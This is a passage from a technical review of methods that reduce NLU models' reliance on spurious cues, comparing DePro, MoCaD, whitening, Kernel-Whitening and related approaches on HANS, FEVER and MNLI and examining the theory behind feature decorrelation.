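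Choosing the best of several test scores inflates the result. Suppose six map sizes are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. Modarressi and colleagues found a spread of 1.5 points on HANS for product of experts. With that spread, an average of five runs has a standard error of 0.67 points, and the highest of six such averages will on average be about 0.85 points above the true value. An error of this size wouldn't change the comparison with plain BERT, but it would be nearly three times DePro's reported lead over MoCaD.

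The tests of Kernel-Whitening, a method related to DePro, have the same problem. Gao and colleagues trained for five epochs and evaluated the checkpoints "with top-2 performance" on the challenge sets, but didn't say which data they used to rank the checkpoints. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* used a stricter procedure. It reimplemented several down-weighting methods in one codebase, ran them with five seeds and tuned new settings on in-distribution accuracy only. All of the methods still beat plain BERT on the non-entailed HANS pairs.

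### The lead over MoCaD

Dou and colleagues list MoCaD at 70.0% on HANS, 0.3 points below DePro. But Xiong and colleagues report a best result of 70.7% for MoCaD with an early-stopped bias model, with a spread of 1.0. The later papers on Kernel-Whitening and CausalAPM, which share several authors with the DePro paper, both use 70.7%.

The lower score matches a different variant of MoCaD, which combines the simpler calibration method with DRiFt, a close relative of product of experts. The FEVER comparison also seems to use DRiFt. According to the DePro paper, DePro is 0.5 points behind MoCaD on Symmetric v1, which implies a score of 65.7% for MoCaD. Xiong and colleagues got 65.7% for DRiFt with Dirichlet calibration, while product of experts reached 65.9%. The comparisons therefore seem to use the best DRiFt result on each test set, perhaps because Dou and colleagues took DRiFt to be the standard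 form of the method.

DePro scores 0.4 points lower than the strongest variant on HANS and 0.9 points higher on MNLI. When researchers also give MoCaD the word-overlap cue, it scores higher than DePro on both datasets.

Differences this small are not enough to rank the methods on HANS. If both methods have a spread of one point and five runs each, their averages must differ by about 1.5 points to be significantly different under a standard test. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.3 points would take roughly 175 runs of each method.

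DePro and MoCaD have nearly the same accuracy on FEVER, which is favorable to DePro because MoCaD used prior knowledge of the bias there. Xiong and colleagues used a bias model that sees only the claim, so they had to know where the cues were. DePro did not have that information, unless tuning on the challenge sets supplied some of it. Dou and colleagues classify MoCaD as a method that needs no prior knowledge, which is true of its early-stopped version on MNLI but not of the version used on FEVER.

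DePro also trains in a single stage, with no separate bias model. Gao and colleagues found that MoCaD takes about 2.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. They didn't time DePro, so it is unknown how much training time it saves.

### Later comparisons

No independent group appears to have published a replication of DePro or a comparison that includes it. In related work, the Kernel-Whitening paper cites DePro but doesn't include it in its results, and Gao and colleagues compared CausalAPM with nine other methods, none of which was DePro.

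Modarressi and colleagues reran four of the rival methods with six seeds each and found "significant discrepancies" between the published scores and their own. Product of experts plus ordinary loss has a published score of 57.9% on FEVER Symmetric v1, but it scored 62.6% in their rerun, with a spread of 2.5 points. They had also cleaned the data, because FEVER replaces brackets with codes that BERT's tokenizer breaks into several pieces. It is unclear whether the cleaning caused the rise of almost five points, which is about as large as the difference between DePro's scores in the two versions of its paper.

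## How does it compare with other ways of changing the features?

DePro's decorrelation step changes the weight of each example, and BERT adjusts its features in response. Other methods transform the sentence vector, add a loss term that reshapes it, or delete directions from it. Whitening, the simplest of these, scores about as well on HANS as the more elaborate methods.

### Linear whitening

Whitening gives a set of features an average of zero, equal variances and no linear correlation. It takes three steps.

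1. **Center.** Subtract each feature's average from it.
2. **Rotate.** Replace the features with the principal directions, which are weighted sums of the features that are uncorrelated with one another.
3. **Rescale.** Divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation.

In the earlier set of 100 examples, the relevant variable $r$ and the irrelevant variable $s$ are each $-1$ or $1$. They agree in 90 examples, so their correlation is 0.8. The principal directions are the sum $r+s$, with a variance of 3.6, and the difference $r-s$, with a variance of 0.4. Before whitening, every example lies 1.41 from the center. After whitening, the agreeing examples lie 1.05 from the center and the disagreeing ones lie 3.16 from it. Whitening therefore moves the rare counterexamples away from the center, which gives them more influence on a linear classifier.

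After whitening, $r$ and $s$ still agree in 90% of the examples, and a classifier can still compute either one from the new coordinates. Predicting the label from $s$ alone remains 90% accurate, whereas decorrelation weights reduce that accuracy to 50%. Whitening does remove the advantage that a large irrelevant feature has when training penalizes large coefficients.

### Kernel-Whitening

Linear whitening leaves nonlinear dependence in place. To remove that too, Gao and colleagues designed Kernel-Whitening, which uses the Nyström approximation instead of random Fourier features. RFF draws its functions at random without looking at the data, while Nyström builds them from the data. It picks some examples as landmarks and describes every other example by its similarity to them:

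$$\varphi(z) = k_S(z)\, G_S^{-1/2}.$$

Here $k_S(z)$ is the row of kernel values between $z$ and each landmark, and $G_S$ is the matrix of kernel values between each pair of landmarks. The inner product of $\varphi(z)$ and $\varphi(z')$ approximates the kernel $k(z, z')$, and equals it if $z$ or $z'$ is a landmark.

DePro applies its cosines to one feature at a time and uses them only to learn sample weights, so its classifier still receives $z$. Kernel-Whitening applies a Gaussian kernel to the whole sentence vector, and its classifier receives $\varphi(z)$, which has 64 or 384 coordinates in the main experiments. It then learns sample weights that reduce the covariances between these coordinates. It takes the kernel's landmarks from the current batch of 32 and from a saved set, which it updates with the same blending rule as StableNet.

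The paper leaves some doubt about what the method does. The text mentions a linear normalization after the kernel map, but the printed algorithm has no such step, so the sample weights alone would have to reduce the covariances. Some of the landmarks also change with every batch, so their coordinates measure similarity to different sentences from one batch to the next, and the paper doesn't explain how a classifier can use them.

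The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over four random seeds. The MNLI column uses the mismatched part, and a number after a method name is the number of coordinates.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 84.3 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Linear whitening, 64 | 84.3 | 69.9 | 86.7 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 82.5 | 34.7 |
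| Kernel-Whitening, 64 | 84.4 | 70.1 | 87.4 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 91.2 | 32.4 |
| Linear whitening, 384 | 83.7 | 70.4 | 85.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 75.3 | 41.3 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 384 | 83.9 | 70.9 | 87.8 | 66.2 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 43.2 |

All four whitened models gain about nine points on HANS, and DePro's score of 70.3% is in the same range as theirs. The size of the gain is uncertain because Gao and colleagues ran the whitening methods themselves but seem to have taken the plain BERT scores from earlier papers. HANS scores also depend heavily on training length, which may have differed.

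On PAWS, the larger Kernel-Whitening model gains 33 points of accuracy on pairs that aren't paraphrases and loses 24 on pairs that are. The mean of the two accuracies rises only from 53% to 58%, so most of the change is again a shift towards answering "not a paraphrase". The smaller model does better, with a mean of 62%, because it loses only six points on paraphrases.

Kernel-Whitening also adds fairly little training time. An epoch on MNLI takes 138% as long as with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 264% for MoCaD. Linear whitening takes 146% as long because it has to decompose a larger matrix.

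### How much does the nonlinear part add?

On HANS, Kernel-Whitening improves very little on linear whitening. With 384 coordinates, linear whitening gains 9.3 points over plain BERT and Kernel-Whitening gains 9.8. If individual runs have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two four-run averages has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the 0.5-point lead could easily be chance. A third method, BERT-flow, trains an invertible network to give the vectors a normal distribution. It can also remove nonlinear dependence, but it scores only 69.1%.

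Elsewhere the results are mixed. On FEVER Symmetric v2, the kernel version is 2.0 points ahead with 384 coordinates but only 0.3 ahead with 64. On v1, it is 0.6 points behind with 64 coordinates. Its clearest advantage is on PAWS with 64 coordinates, where its mean accuracy is about three points higher, but that advantage disappears with 384.

Even these differences don't isolate the kernel's effect, because Kernel-Whitening also learns sample weights, and Gao and colleagues didn't test either the kernel map or the weights alone.

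The difference may be small because BERT's final classifier is linear. If an irrelevant feature depends on a relevant one only nonlinearly, a linear classifier can make little use of the irrelevant feature in place of the relevant one. This can't be the whole explanation, because StableNet's final classifier is also linear, and random Fourier features did help it on photographs.

### Whitening without further training

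Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tested linear whitening by itself. They fine-tuned a network, froze it, whitened its final features and fitted a new linear classifier (a linear probe).

Their argument starts from the max-margin classifier. Suppose a linear classifier can get every training label right. As the penalty on its coefficients approaches zero, logistic regression approaches the classifier with the smallest sum of squared coefficients among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent without a penalty leads to the same classifier. If $v_k$ is the coefficient on whitened coordinate $k$, the sum of squares in the original coordinates is

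$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along principal direction $k$, also called an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Large features therefore have the same advantage here as under an explicit penalty, and whitening removes it by making every $\lambda_k$ equal to 1.

The max-margin classifier must still classify the counterexamples correctly, but with enough noise features it can do so by memorizing them. Holstege and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training examples and an irrelevant feature that had five times the scale of the relevant one and pointed to the correct label in about 90% of the examples. As they added noise features, the ordinary classifier used the irrelevant feature to classify the majority and the noise to classify the rest, and its accuracy fell on new data without the correlation. The whitened classifier was almost perfect when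 there were fewer noise features than examples, and it remained far more accurate than the ordinary one beyond that point.

They also derived the values that the whitened classifier's coefficients approach as the numbers of noise features and examples both grow, with more noise features than examples. For the simulation's settings, the formulas give 0.973 for the relevant feature and 0.0042 for the irrelevant one. Even at five times the scale, the irrelevant feature changes the classifier's score by only about 0.02, compared with 0.97 for the relevant one.

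Whitening can greatly amplify noise when the number of features is close to the number of examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training data, and whitening divides by their standard deviations. Holstege and colleagues reduced this problem with a shrinkage estimator, which corrects the estimated variances.

### Birds and negation words

Whitening worked well on real photographs. In the Waterbirds image set, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher with whitening than with untreated features, and 23.6 points higher than with standardization, which equalizes the features' variances but leaves their correlations. Standardization alone therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. Whitening also brought a significant gain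 on CelebA, a set of portraits in which hair color correlates with gender.

Whitening brought no significant gain on MultiNLI, where the cue was a negation word in the hypothesis. In the training data, 11,158 contradictions contained such a word, compared with 3,513 examples for the other two labels combined. The result was similar with DeBERTa-v3, a newer relative of BERT. Combining whitening with NeuronTune, which drops features associated with errors, lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points.

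Whitening did shift the MultiNLI classifier toward relying on directions with less variance, as it did the image classifiers. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this doesn't reduce reliance on negation because negation isn't a "simple" feature, by which they mean one with high variance. They add that a model may need negation words to recognize entailment. In the earlier example, "The museum never opens on Mondays" follows from the premise only because it contains "never".

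Another possible explanation is the number of features relative to training examples. ResNet-50, the image network, has 2,048 final features for fewer than 5,000 Waterbirds images, so the probe can memorize exceptions, as in the simulation. BERT-base has 768 features for 206,175 MultiNLI training examples, so a linear probe is much less able to memorize exceptions.

These results don't directly contradict those from 2022. In Kernel-Whitening and DePro, BERT's layers keep training and can produce different features, while a linear probe leaves the layers fixed. Both 2022 methods also learn sample weights, which can weaken the association between a cue and the label. HANS also tests word overlap, which influenced BERT more than negation did in the UNMASK experiments. DePro gained 9.2 points on HANS but only 1.9 on MNLI-hard, where the cues are words in the hypothesis, so its results also suggest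 that word overlap is easier to correct.

### A covariance penalty with reweighting

In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) improved accuracy on the same negation cue with CCR, a method that trains in two stages.

In its first stage, CCR fine-tunes BERT with an added layer of 128 features and penalizes the covariances between them. This trains the network to produce less correlated features, whereas StableNet and DePro hold the features fixed while they reduce dependence. The penalty applies only to linear correlation.

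In the second stage, CCR retrains only the final classifier, using reweighted examples. Within each label, it separates the training examples that the first-stage model got right from those it got wrong, and gives the smaller group more weight. This is down-weighting that uses the first-stage model's errors instead of a bias model, so nobody has to label the cue in the training data.

CCR also adds a term that is supposed to favor features with a causal effect on the label. It removes one feature at a time and compares the predictions. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.9 with a feature and 0.2 without it. The standard lower bound on the probability that the feature is both necessary and sufficient is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. The formula in the paper instead subtracts the probability of a *wrong* label without the feature, which gives $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. If removing the feature left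 the probability of the correct label at 0.9, the feature would score 0.8 under that formula and zero under the standard one. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the printed version, they rewarded classifiers that don't depend on any single feature.

The table gives MultiNLI results in percent. JTT and AFR give more weight to examples on which a first model did badly. DFR retrains the final classifier on a small set balanced by cue and label, and Group-DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so both need labels for the cue.

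| Method | Needs cue labels to train | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| JTT | no | 78.6 | 72.6 |
| AFR | no | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CCR | no | 80.7 | 75.2 |
| DFR | yes | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| Group-DRO | yes | 81.4 | 77.7 |

CCR gains 7.3 points in the worst group, but AFR gains 5.5 by reweighting alone. The covariance penalty and the causal term therefore account for at most about two points, and Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once.

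Ordinary fine-tuning reached 85.0% accuracy in the worst group on Yelp reviews that a language model had rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, depending on the rating. CCR's linear decorrelation (a covariance penalty) alone raised this to 86.6%, reweighting alone to 85.7%, and the whole method to 88.7%. Decorrelation was the most useful single part in this test, and reweighting helped more when combined with it.

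### Choosing which examples should look alike

Comparing pairs of examples can also reshape features. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced DCT, which adds a contrastive loss to ordinary training. Like InfoNCE, this loss is lower when an example's vector is close to those of its positives and far from those of its negatives.

A small bias model, TinyBERT, helps choose both the positives and the negatives. The positives have the same label as the example but come from cases that the bias model misclassified with high confidence, and DCT picks those whose vectors are least similar to the example's. For a contradiction containing "never", a positive might be a contradiction with complete word overlap, which the bias model misclassifies as entailment. The hardest negative has a different label, but its vector in the bias model is the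 closest to the example's, so it probably shares the cue. An entailed pair containing "never" would be a good candidate.

The method doesn't need a named cue, but it needs a weak model that learns the cues first. It raised HANS accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3% and left MNLI accuracy at 84.2%. With randomly chosen positives and negatives, HANS accuracy was only 63.2%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right examples.

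Lyu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect cues from the sentence vector. On MNLI, these classifiers detected negation words with 85.4% accuracy in plain BERT, 80.3% in DCT, and 87% to 89% in three down-weighting methods. The higher accuracy for down-weighting is consistent with earlier evidence that debiasing can make cues easier to extract. DCT is therefore unusual in making a cue harder to detect while improving accuracy on a challenge set, but most of the information about the cue remains in the vector.

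### Deleting part of the vector

A more direct approach is to delete the irrelevant information. *Less is Better* (Wu and Gui, 2022) maps the sentence vector into a low-dimensional subspace meant to hold only the relevant features. INLP instead trains a linear classifier to predict the cue from the vector, removes the directions that classifier uses, and repeats the process with a new classifier. INLP requires labels for the cue.

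Deleting directions is risky because they often carry useful information too. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) cites evidence that cues are closely entangled with the rest of the sentence vector, so methods such as INLP often lower accuracy on the task. Whitening avoids this loss if it keeps every direction, because the transformation is then reversible. The versions with 64 or 384 coordinates discard some information.

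Linear deletion also leaves traces that a nonlinear classifier can find. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) tried to solve this by deleting directions in a kernel's space of functions, using gender as the test case. The method worked reasonably well against classifiers that used the same kernel, but other nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender. Changing the kernel, or only its settings, changes the functions available to a classifier, so removing everything detectable with one set of functions may leave information detectable with another.

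*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the general problem as largely open and warned that nonlinear transformations may damage information unrelated to the concept.

Random Fourier features have a similar limit, because DePro reduces only the dependence that a few cosines from one kernel can detect. This probably matters less for DePro, because erasure has to withstand any classifier someone might train later, while DePro only needs its own linear classifier to stop relying on the cue.

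### Later uses of random Fourier features

*Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) later used RFF decorrelation in DecoRemoval, a method for removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model, for instance after a privacy request, without retraining from scratch. DecoRemoval learns sample weights with the same printed formula as StableNet and DePro, including the weight that enters twice. It then estimates how the final classifier would change without the deleted examples.

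On the film-review dataset SST-2, DecoRemoval reached 90.5% accuracy after removing 1,000 examples, compared with 91.8% for full retraining and 89.7% for Certified Removal, an earlier method that also avoids retraining. These results measure how closely DecoRemoval matches retraining, but they don't measure whether it makes a model less reliant on a cue.

Yang and colleagues warn that the RFF map "may also disperse discriminative information across dimensions", which can make training on the mapped features unstable. They give this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result. The warning applies mainly when the network uses the mapped features as inputs, as theirs does. DePro's classifier doesn't take the map's cosines as inputs, so the map can't scatter the information the classifier uses. This difference may also explain why DecoRemoval improved with larger maps, up to about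 1,000 dimensions, while DePro got worse when its map had more than a few cosines per feature.

### Kernel methods for reward models

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses a kernel measure of dependence, in this case to align large language models, though apparently without random Fourier features. It adds a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy to a reward model's training loss. The method divides answers into bins according to a specified spurious variable, such as length, and penalizes differences between the bins' score distributions. Unlike DePro, it requires developers to know the spurious cue and measure it. It also makes scores similar across bins even when they should differ, for example if longer answers are better on average.

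*Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) deals with models that must satisfy several values at once. It uses HSIC to measure the dependence it tries to reduce, because mutual information is harder to compute. It estimates HSIC from full kernel matrices, so random Fourier features would save much computation only with large batches.

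## When does making features independent remove a spurious correlation?

StableNet and DePro rest on the same argument, which has three premises:

1. The label depends only on the relevant features.
2. Irrelevant features predict the label only because they depend on the relevant ones.
3. Sample weights can remove that dependence.

If all three premises hold, an irrelevant feature carries no information about the label in the weighted data, so using it does not help a classifier predict the label there. Zhang and colleagues state the second premise explicitly, attributing spurious correlations to correlations between irrelevant and relevant features. They call decorrelating all features, including relevant ones, "a conservative solution".

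### What the theorem guarantees

In a paper first posted in 2021, Xu and colleagues proved a version of this argument for covariate shift, which is a change in how common different inputs are while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In the earlier crop example, moving to a region with more extreme rainfall is a covariate shift as long as the same rainfall still produces the same yield. The proof also assumes that every kind of input in the test data occurs in training.

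The proof is about the smallest set of variables that predicts the label as well as all the variables together. Formally, it is the smallest set $R$ for which

$$E[Y \mid R] = E[Y \mid X],$$

where $X$ contains every variable. Xu and colleagues call it the minimal stable variable set. For crops, it contains rainfall but not insurance, because insurance says nothing more about the yield once the rainfall is known. They show that there is exactly one such set if every combination of the variables' possible values has a positive probability.

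If sample weights make all the variables mutually independent, a linear regression fitted to unlimited weighted data gives every variable outside the set a coefficient of zero, even if the true relationship isn't linear. Each variable inside the set gets a nonzero coefficient under some choice of weights. In rare cases the regression can still miss one of these variables, for example if the yield falls equally when rainfall is above or below normal.

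With finite data, the squared error in the coefficients has two main parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. The other grows with $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared error of the weights, and doesn't go away with more examples unless the weights improve too. The bound also requires

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\Lambda}{\sqrt{E\|X\|^4}},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. If BERT's 768 features have an average of zero and a variance of 1 both before and after weighting, this means that $\varepsilon$ has to be below about 0.0013. The weights average 1, so they would need to be accurate to roughly a tenth of a percent. Weights learned from batches of 32 won't be. The bound may be very loose, and worse weights may work well in practice, but then the theorem isn't the reason.

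The theorem also requires mutual independence, whereas StableNet and DePro only compare features in pairs. Suppose two relevant features are independent, each is $-1$ or $1$ equally often, and the label is their product. An irrelevant feature that matches the label 95% of the time is still independent of each relevant feature, so there is no pairwise dependence for the weights to remove. A linear classifier can't compute the product from the two relevant features, so it will use the irrelevant one until the network learns a feature for the product.

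Xu and colleagues warn that their definition may not apply to tasks with more than two labels, which would exclude three-way inference. They leave this case to future work, but treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question seems a natural way to handle it.

They tested the theory on simulated data with ten variables, five of them relevant, and 10,000 training examples. DWR and SRDO identified the relevant variables better than standard selection methods, and models trained on the variables they selected had the lowest errors under distribution shift. DWR, which removes only linear correlation, failed when the spurious correlation was strong and a small neural network generated part of the outcome. Because the simulated outcome was built to depend only on the relevant variables, these results show how well the weights work when the theory's premises are true. They don't show whether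 language data satisfy those premises.

### When the label causes the cue

An MNLI annotator who needs a contradiction may write "never" because of the label, so the word has a link to the label that doesn't pass through the relevant evidence. The numerical example below is made up for illustration.

Let $V$ be a relevant variable and $S$ an irrelevant one. Both are $-1$ or $1$, like the label $Y$, whose two values are equally common. Each matches the label with probability 0.9, and they are independent once the label is known. Decorrelation computes its weights from $V$ and $S$ alone:

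| | Share of the data | $S$ matches the label | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ and $S$ agree | 82% | 98.8% | 0.61 | 50% |
| $V$ and $S$ differ | 18% | 50% | 2.78 | 50% |

The weights make $V$ and $S$ independent, but $S$ still predicts the label with 74% accuracy, down from 90%, where chance is 50%. The accuracy of $V$ also falls to 74%.

The weights have no effect on the classifier. The expected label is exactly $0.488(V+S)$, so a linear regression gives both variables a coefficient of 0.488 with or without the weights. If $S$ matches the label only 10% of the time in the test data, this classifier is right 50% of the time, guessing at random when $V$ and $S$ differ. A classifier using $V$ alone would still be right 90% of the time.

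None of this contradicts the theorem. $S$ belongs to the minimal stable variable set because it helps predict the label even when we know $V$. The change in the test data also isn't a covariate shift, because the probability that the label is 1 when $V$ and $S$ are both 1 drops from 98.8% to 50%.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) works out which kind of independence to require. The goal is a predictor whose output would stay the same if only the property that shouldn't matter changed. When the task is to predict how many readers find a product review helpful, that property could be the review's sentiment. In this example, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. If an outside factor such as the product type links sentiment to helpfulness, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of sentiment across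 the whole dataset.

When the label causes the text, the output instead has to be independent of the property among examples with the same label. In the example above, $V$ meets this condition. $V$ and $S$ are still dependent overall, agreeing 82% of the time, but only because both follow the label. A method that enforces overall independence here discourages the use of $V$, the variable it should keep.

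Veitch and colleagues treat negation in MNLI as a case where the label causes the text. They trained BERT with a penalty on the difference between its outputs for hypotheses with and without a negation word. The penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy when they computed it separately within each label, but it brought no improvement when they computed it across all labels. In a task based on clothing reviews, a penalty that didn't match the task's causal direction even made the model more sensitive to swapped sentiment words. These results are only indirect evidence about DePro, which doesn't penalize outputs or use the locations of negation words.

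Using the label to set the weights would fix the example. If examples where $S$ matches the label get a weight of 0.556 and the others get 5, $S$ becomes independent of the label and of $V$, while $V$ keeps its 90% accuracy. But this requires knowing that $S$ is the spurious cue, because weighting the examples by $V$ in the same way would make $V$ independent of the label too.

A defender of decorrelation can reply that the example makes $V$ too weak. If the relevant evidence settles the label completely, $S$ adds nothing to it, and decorrelation works no matter what caused the cue. Keeping $S$ at 90% accuracy in the original data gives these results:

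| $V$ matches the label | Accuracy of $S$ after weighting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 99% | 54% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 74% |

This reply is good when applied to the sentences themselves, since careful readers can usually work out the label from them. But the argument depends on how well the model's relevant features predict the label at that point in training. Models pick up cues early in training, when those features still predict the label poorly.

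### When each feature mixes relevant and irrelevant information

The theorem treats every variable as either in the set or outside it, but a network's features may not divide this way. Suppose, in a second made-up example, that the network represents the same $V$ and $S$ by two features, $V+S$ and $V-S$. A linear classifier can do as well with these features as with $V$ and $S$, because half the sum of the two features is $V$ and half their difference is $S$.

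When $V$ and $S$ agree, $V+S$ is 2 or $-2$ and $V-S$ is zero. When they differ, $V+S$ is zero and $V-S$ is 2 or $-2$. Exactly one feature is therefore zero in every example, so we can tell from either feature whether the other is zero. Reweighting can make the features independent only if all the weight is on examples where $V$ and $S$ agree, or all of it is on examples where they differ. A perfect solution to the decorrelation problem therefore makes the shortcut either perfectly reliable or exactly reversed.

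Partial solutions go wrong too. Let $a$ be the weighted share of examples where $V$ and $S$ agree, with positive and negative values equally common. For any function of the first feature and any function of the second, the squared covariance is proportional to

$$a^2(1-a)^2.$$

This is largest at $a = 0.5$, where $V$ and $S$ are independent, and nearly eight times smaller at $a = 0.9$. Gradient descent that starts from 90% agreement will therefore increase the agreement.

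Ordinary covariance between $V+S$ and $V-S$ is zero for every value of $a$, so a linear method would not change the weights. Random Fourier features cause the harm here because they detect the nonlinear dependence.

The example violates the assumption that every combination of feature values has positive probability. Each feature can be 2 and each can be 0, but the combinations (2, 2) and (0, 0) never occur. Xu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because real data always contain some uncertainty. BERT's features are continuous and noisy, so perhaps no combination is strictly impossible and the assumption technically holds. But a combination that occurs once in a million examples will be missing from most batches, and it can't receive any weight in those batches.

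Training might separate $V$ from $S$, but the loss does little to encourage this, since a linear classifier can undo the mixing. A better defence is that StableNet and DePro improved accuracy when the spurious correlation changed. This would be hard to explain if most features were mixed like this and the sample weights fully minimized the dependence statistic. Limits on how uneven the weights can become would also limit the harm.

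### Cues that carry meaning

Both examples assume that the model would be better off without $S$, which isn't true for many language cues. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates irrelevant cues from necessary ones. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive whoever directed the film. Negation is necessary. Given a premise that a sum grows over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, and nobody can tell that without seeing the "not".

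They define the distinction with two probabilities from research on causation:

- **The probability of necessity** is the chance that the label would change if the cue were replaced by something else that fits the sentence.
- **The probability of sufficiency** is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

The director's name has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. Negation and word overlap have a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, which means they matter only together with the rest of the text. For example, if a premise entails "The actor paid the doctor", replacing "doctor" with "guard" lowers the overlap and also breaks the entailment.

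Joshi and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to compare word overlap with an irrelevant cue they had added, "!!" at the end of MNLI hypotheses. For each feature, they grouped examples by that feature, balanced the labels within each group, then trained on one group and tested on the other. For "!!", the choice of training group made little difference. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. The two overlap groups need different knowledge. High-overlap entailments may require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while low-overlap ones may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

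INLP deletes the directions in the sentence vector that reveal a cue. Using it to remove overlap also hurt task accuracy, which fell sharply on the hardest group once the cue was mostly gone. Deleting "!!" had no significant effect. These results help to explain the earlier finding that debiasing can make cues easier to extract, because a model that has learned what "not good" means must still represent the "not".

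They also found that BERT-base correctly classified 12.9% of non-entailed pairs with high overlap in HANS, but 82.5% of such pairs in MNLI's development data. Constructions such as the passive are common in HANS and rare in MNLI, so some of BERT's failures on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than a preference for overlap.

Here decorrelation has a real advantage over deletion. Let $N$ record whether a hypothesis contains a negation and $G$ whether its remaining content agrees with the premise, both as $-1$ or $1$, and let the label depend on their product $C = NG$. If the network has a feature for each of the three, and $N$ and $G$ are independent, then

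$$\text{Cov}(N, C) = E[G]\,(1 - E[N]^2).$$

This is zero only if $G$ is balanced (or $N$ never varies), and the matching formula for $G$ requires $N$ to be balanced. Pairwise decorrelation therefore pushes towards data in which negation alone does not predict the label, but negation combined with content still determines it. This is the desired result for a necessary cue. However, the network needs a feature for $C$, and weights can't supply examples of constructions that the training data lack.

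### Balancing every cue

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) argues that a dataset should have this property for every simple cue. It considers all correlations between single words and labels spurious in a complex language task, because context can reverse what any word contributes. For example, "amazing" predicts a positive review, but not when it is negated ("not amazing") or sarcastic, so a model that relies on the word alone works only to the extent that such uses are rare.

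*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows what it would take to make a word uninformative about a review's sentiment, using a toy grammar for sentences like "the pizza turned out to be delicious". If reviewers use a negated verb 10% of the time, whatever their opinion, then 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive. To make the word uninformative, reviewers would have to negate half of their sentences, and no natural dataset comes close to that rate.

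The toy grammar also shows that a word's correlation with the label can differ from its causal effect. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the opinion. If negation is perfectly balanced, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, although changing either one reverses the label. As Eisenstein notes, these formal criteria treat negation the same way as an adjective, so it takes knowledge of the task to single out "not" as the suspicious word.

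*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing everything is neither possible nor desirable. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each word appears equally often with both labels. A model can still memorize the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well leaves the same problem with longer phrases. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing that predicts the label, so a model could not learn the task.

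They also think that models need default assumptions. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader should assume this unless the text says otherwise. They accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization, but they object to treating it as a complete solution.

The argument about leaving nothing to learn doesn't apply to decorrelation. Decorrelation weights depend only on the features, so they don't change the probability of each label given a combination of features. The data therefore keeps the information that the features jointly carry about the label, including defaults. Unfortunately, this is also why $S$ kept its influence in the first example.

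Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task, so it can't be determined from statistics alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a bird photograph, whose background is irrelevant to classifying birds by appearance but relevant to classifying them by habitat. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) surveyed how researchers use the term "spurious" and found four tests: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalizes, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm. The word "never" passes the third test because a person would use it to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, but it fails the second when a model uses it as a shortcut to predict contradiction, because that shortcut doesn't generalize.

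Decorrelation doesn't need a list of cues, so one could argue that it avoids this dispute. But it works without a list only by assuming that the model should use whatever still predicts the label after weighting.

### Do weights matter in a network that fits every example?

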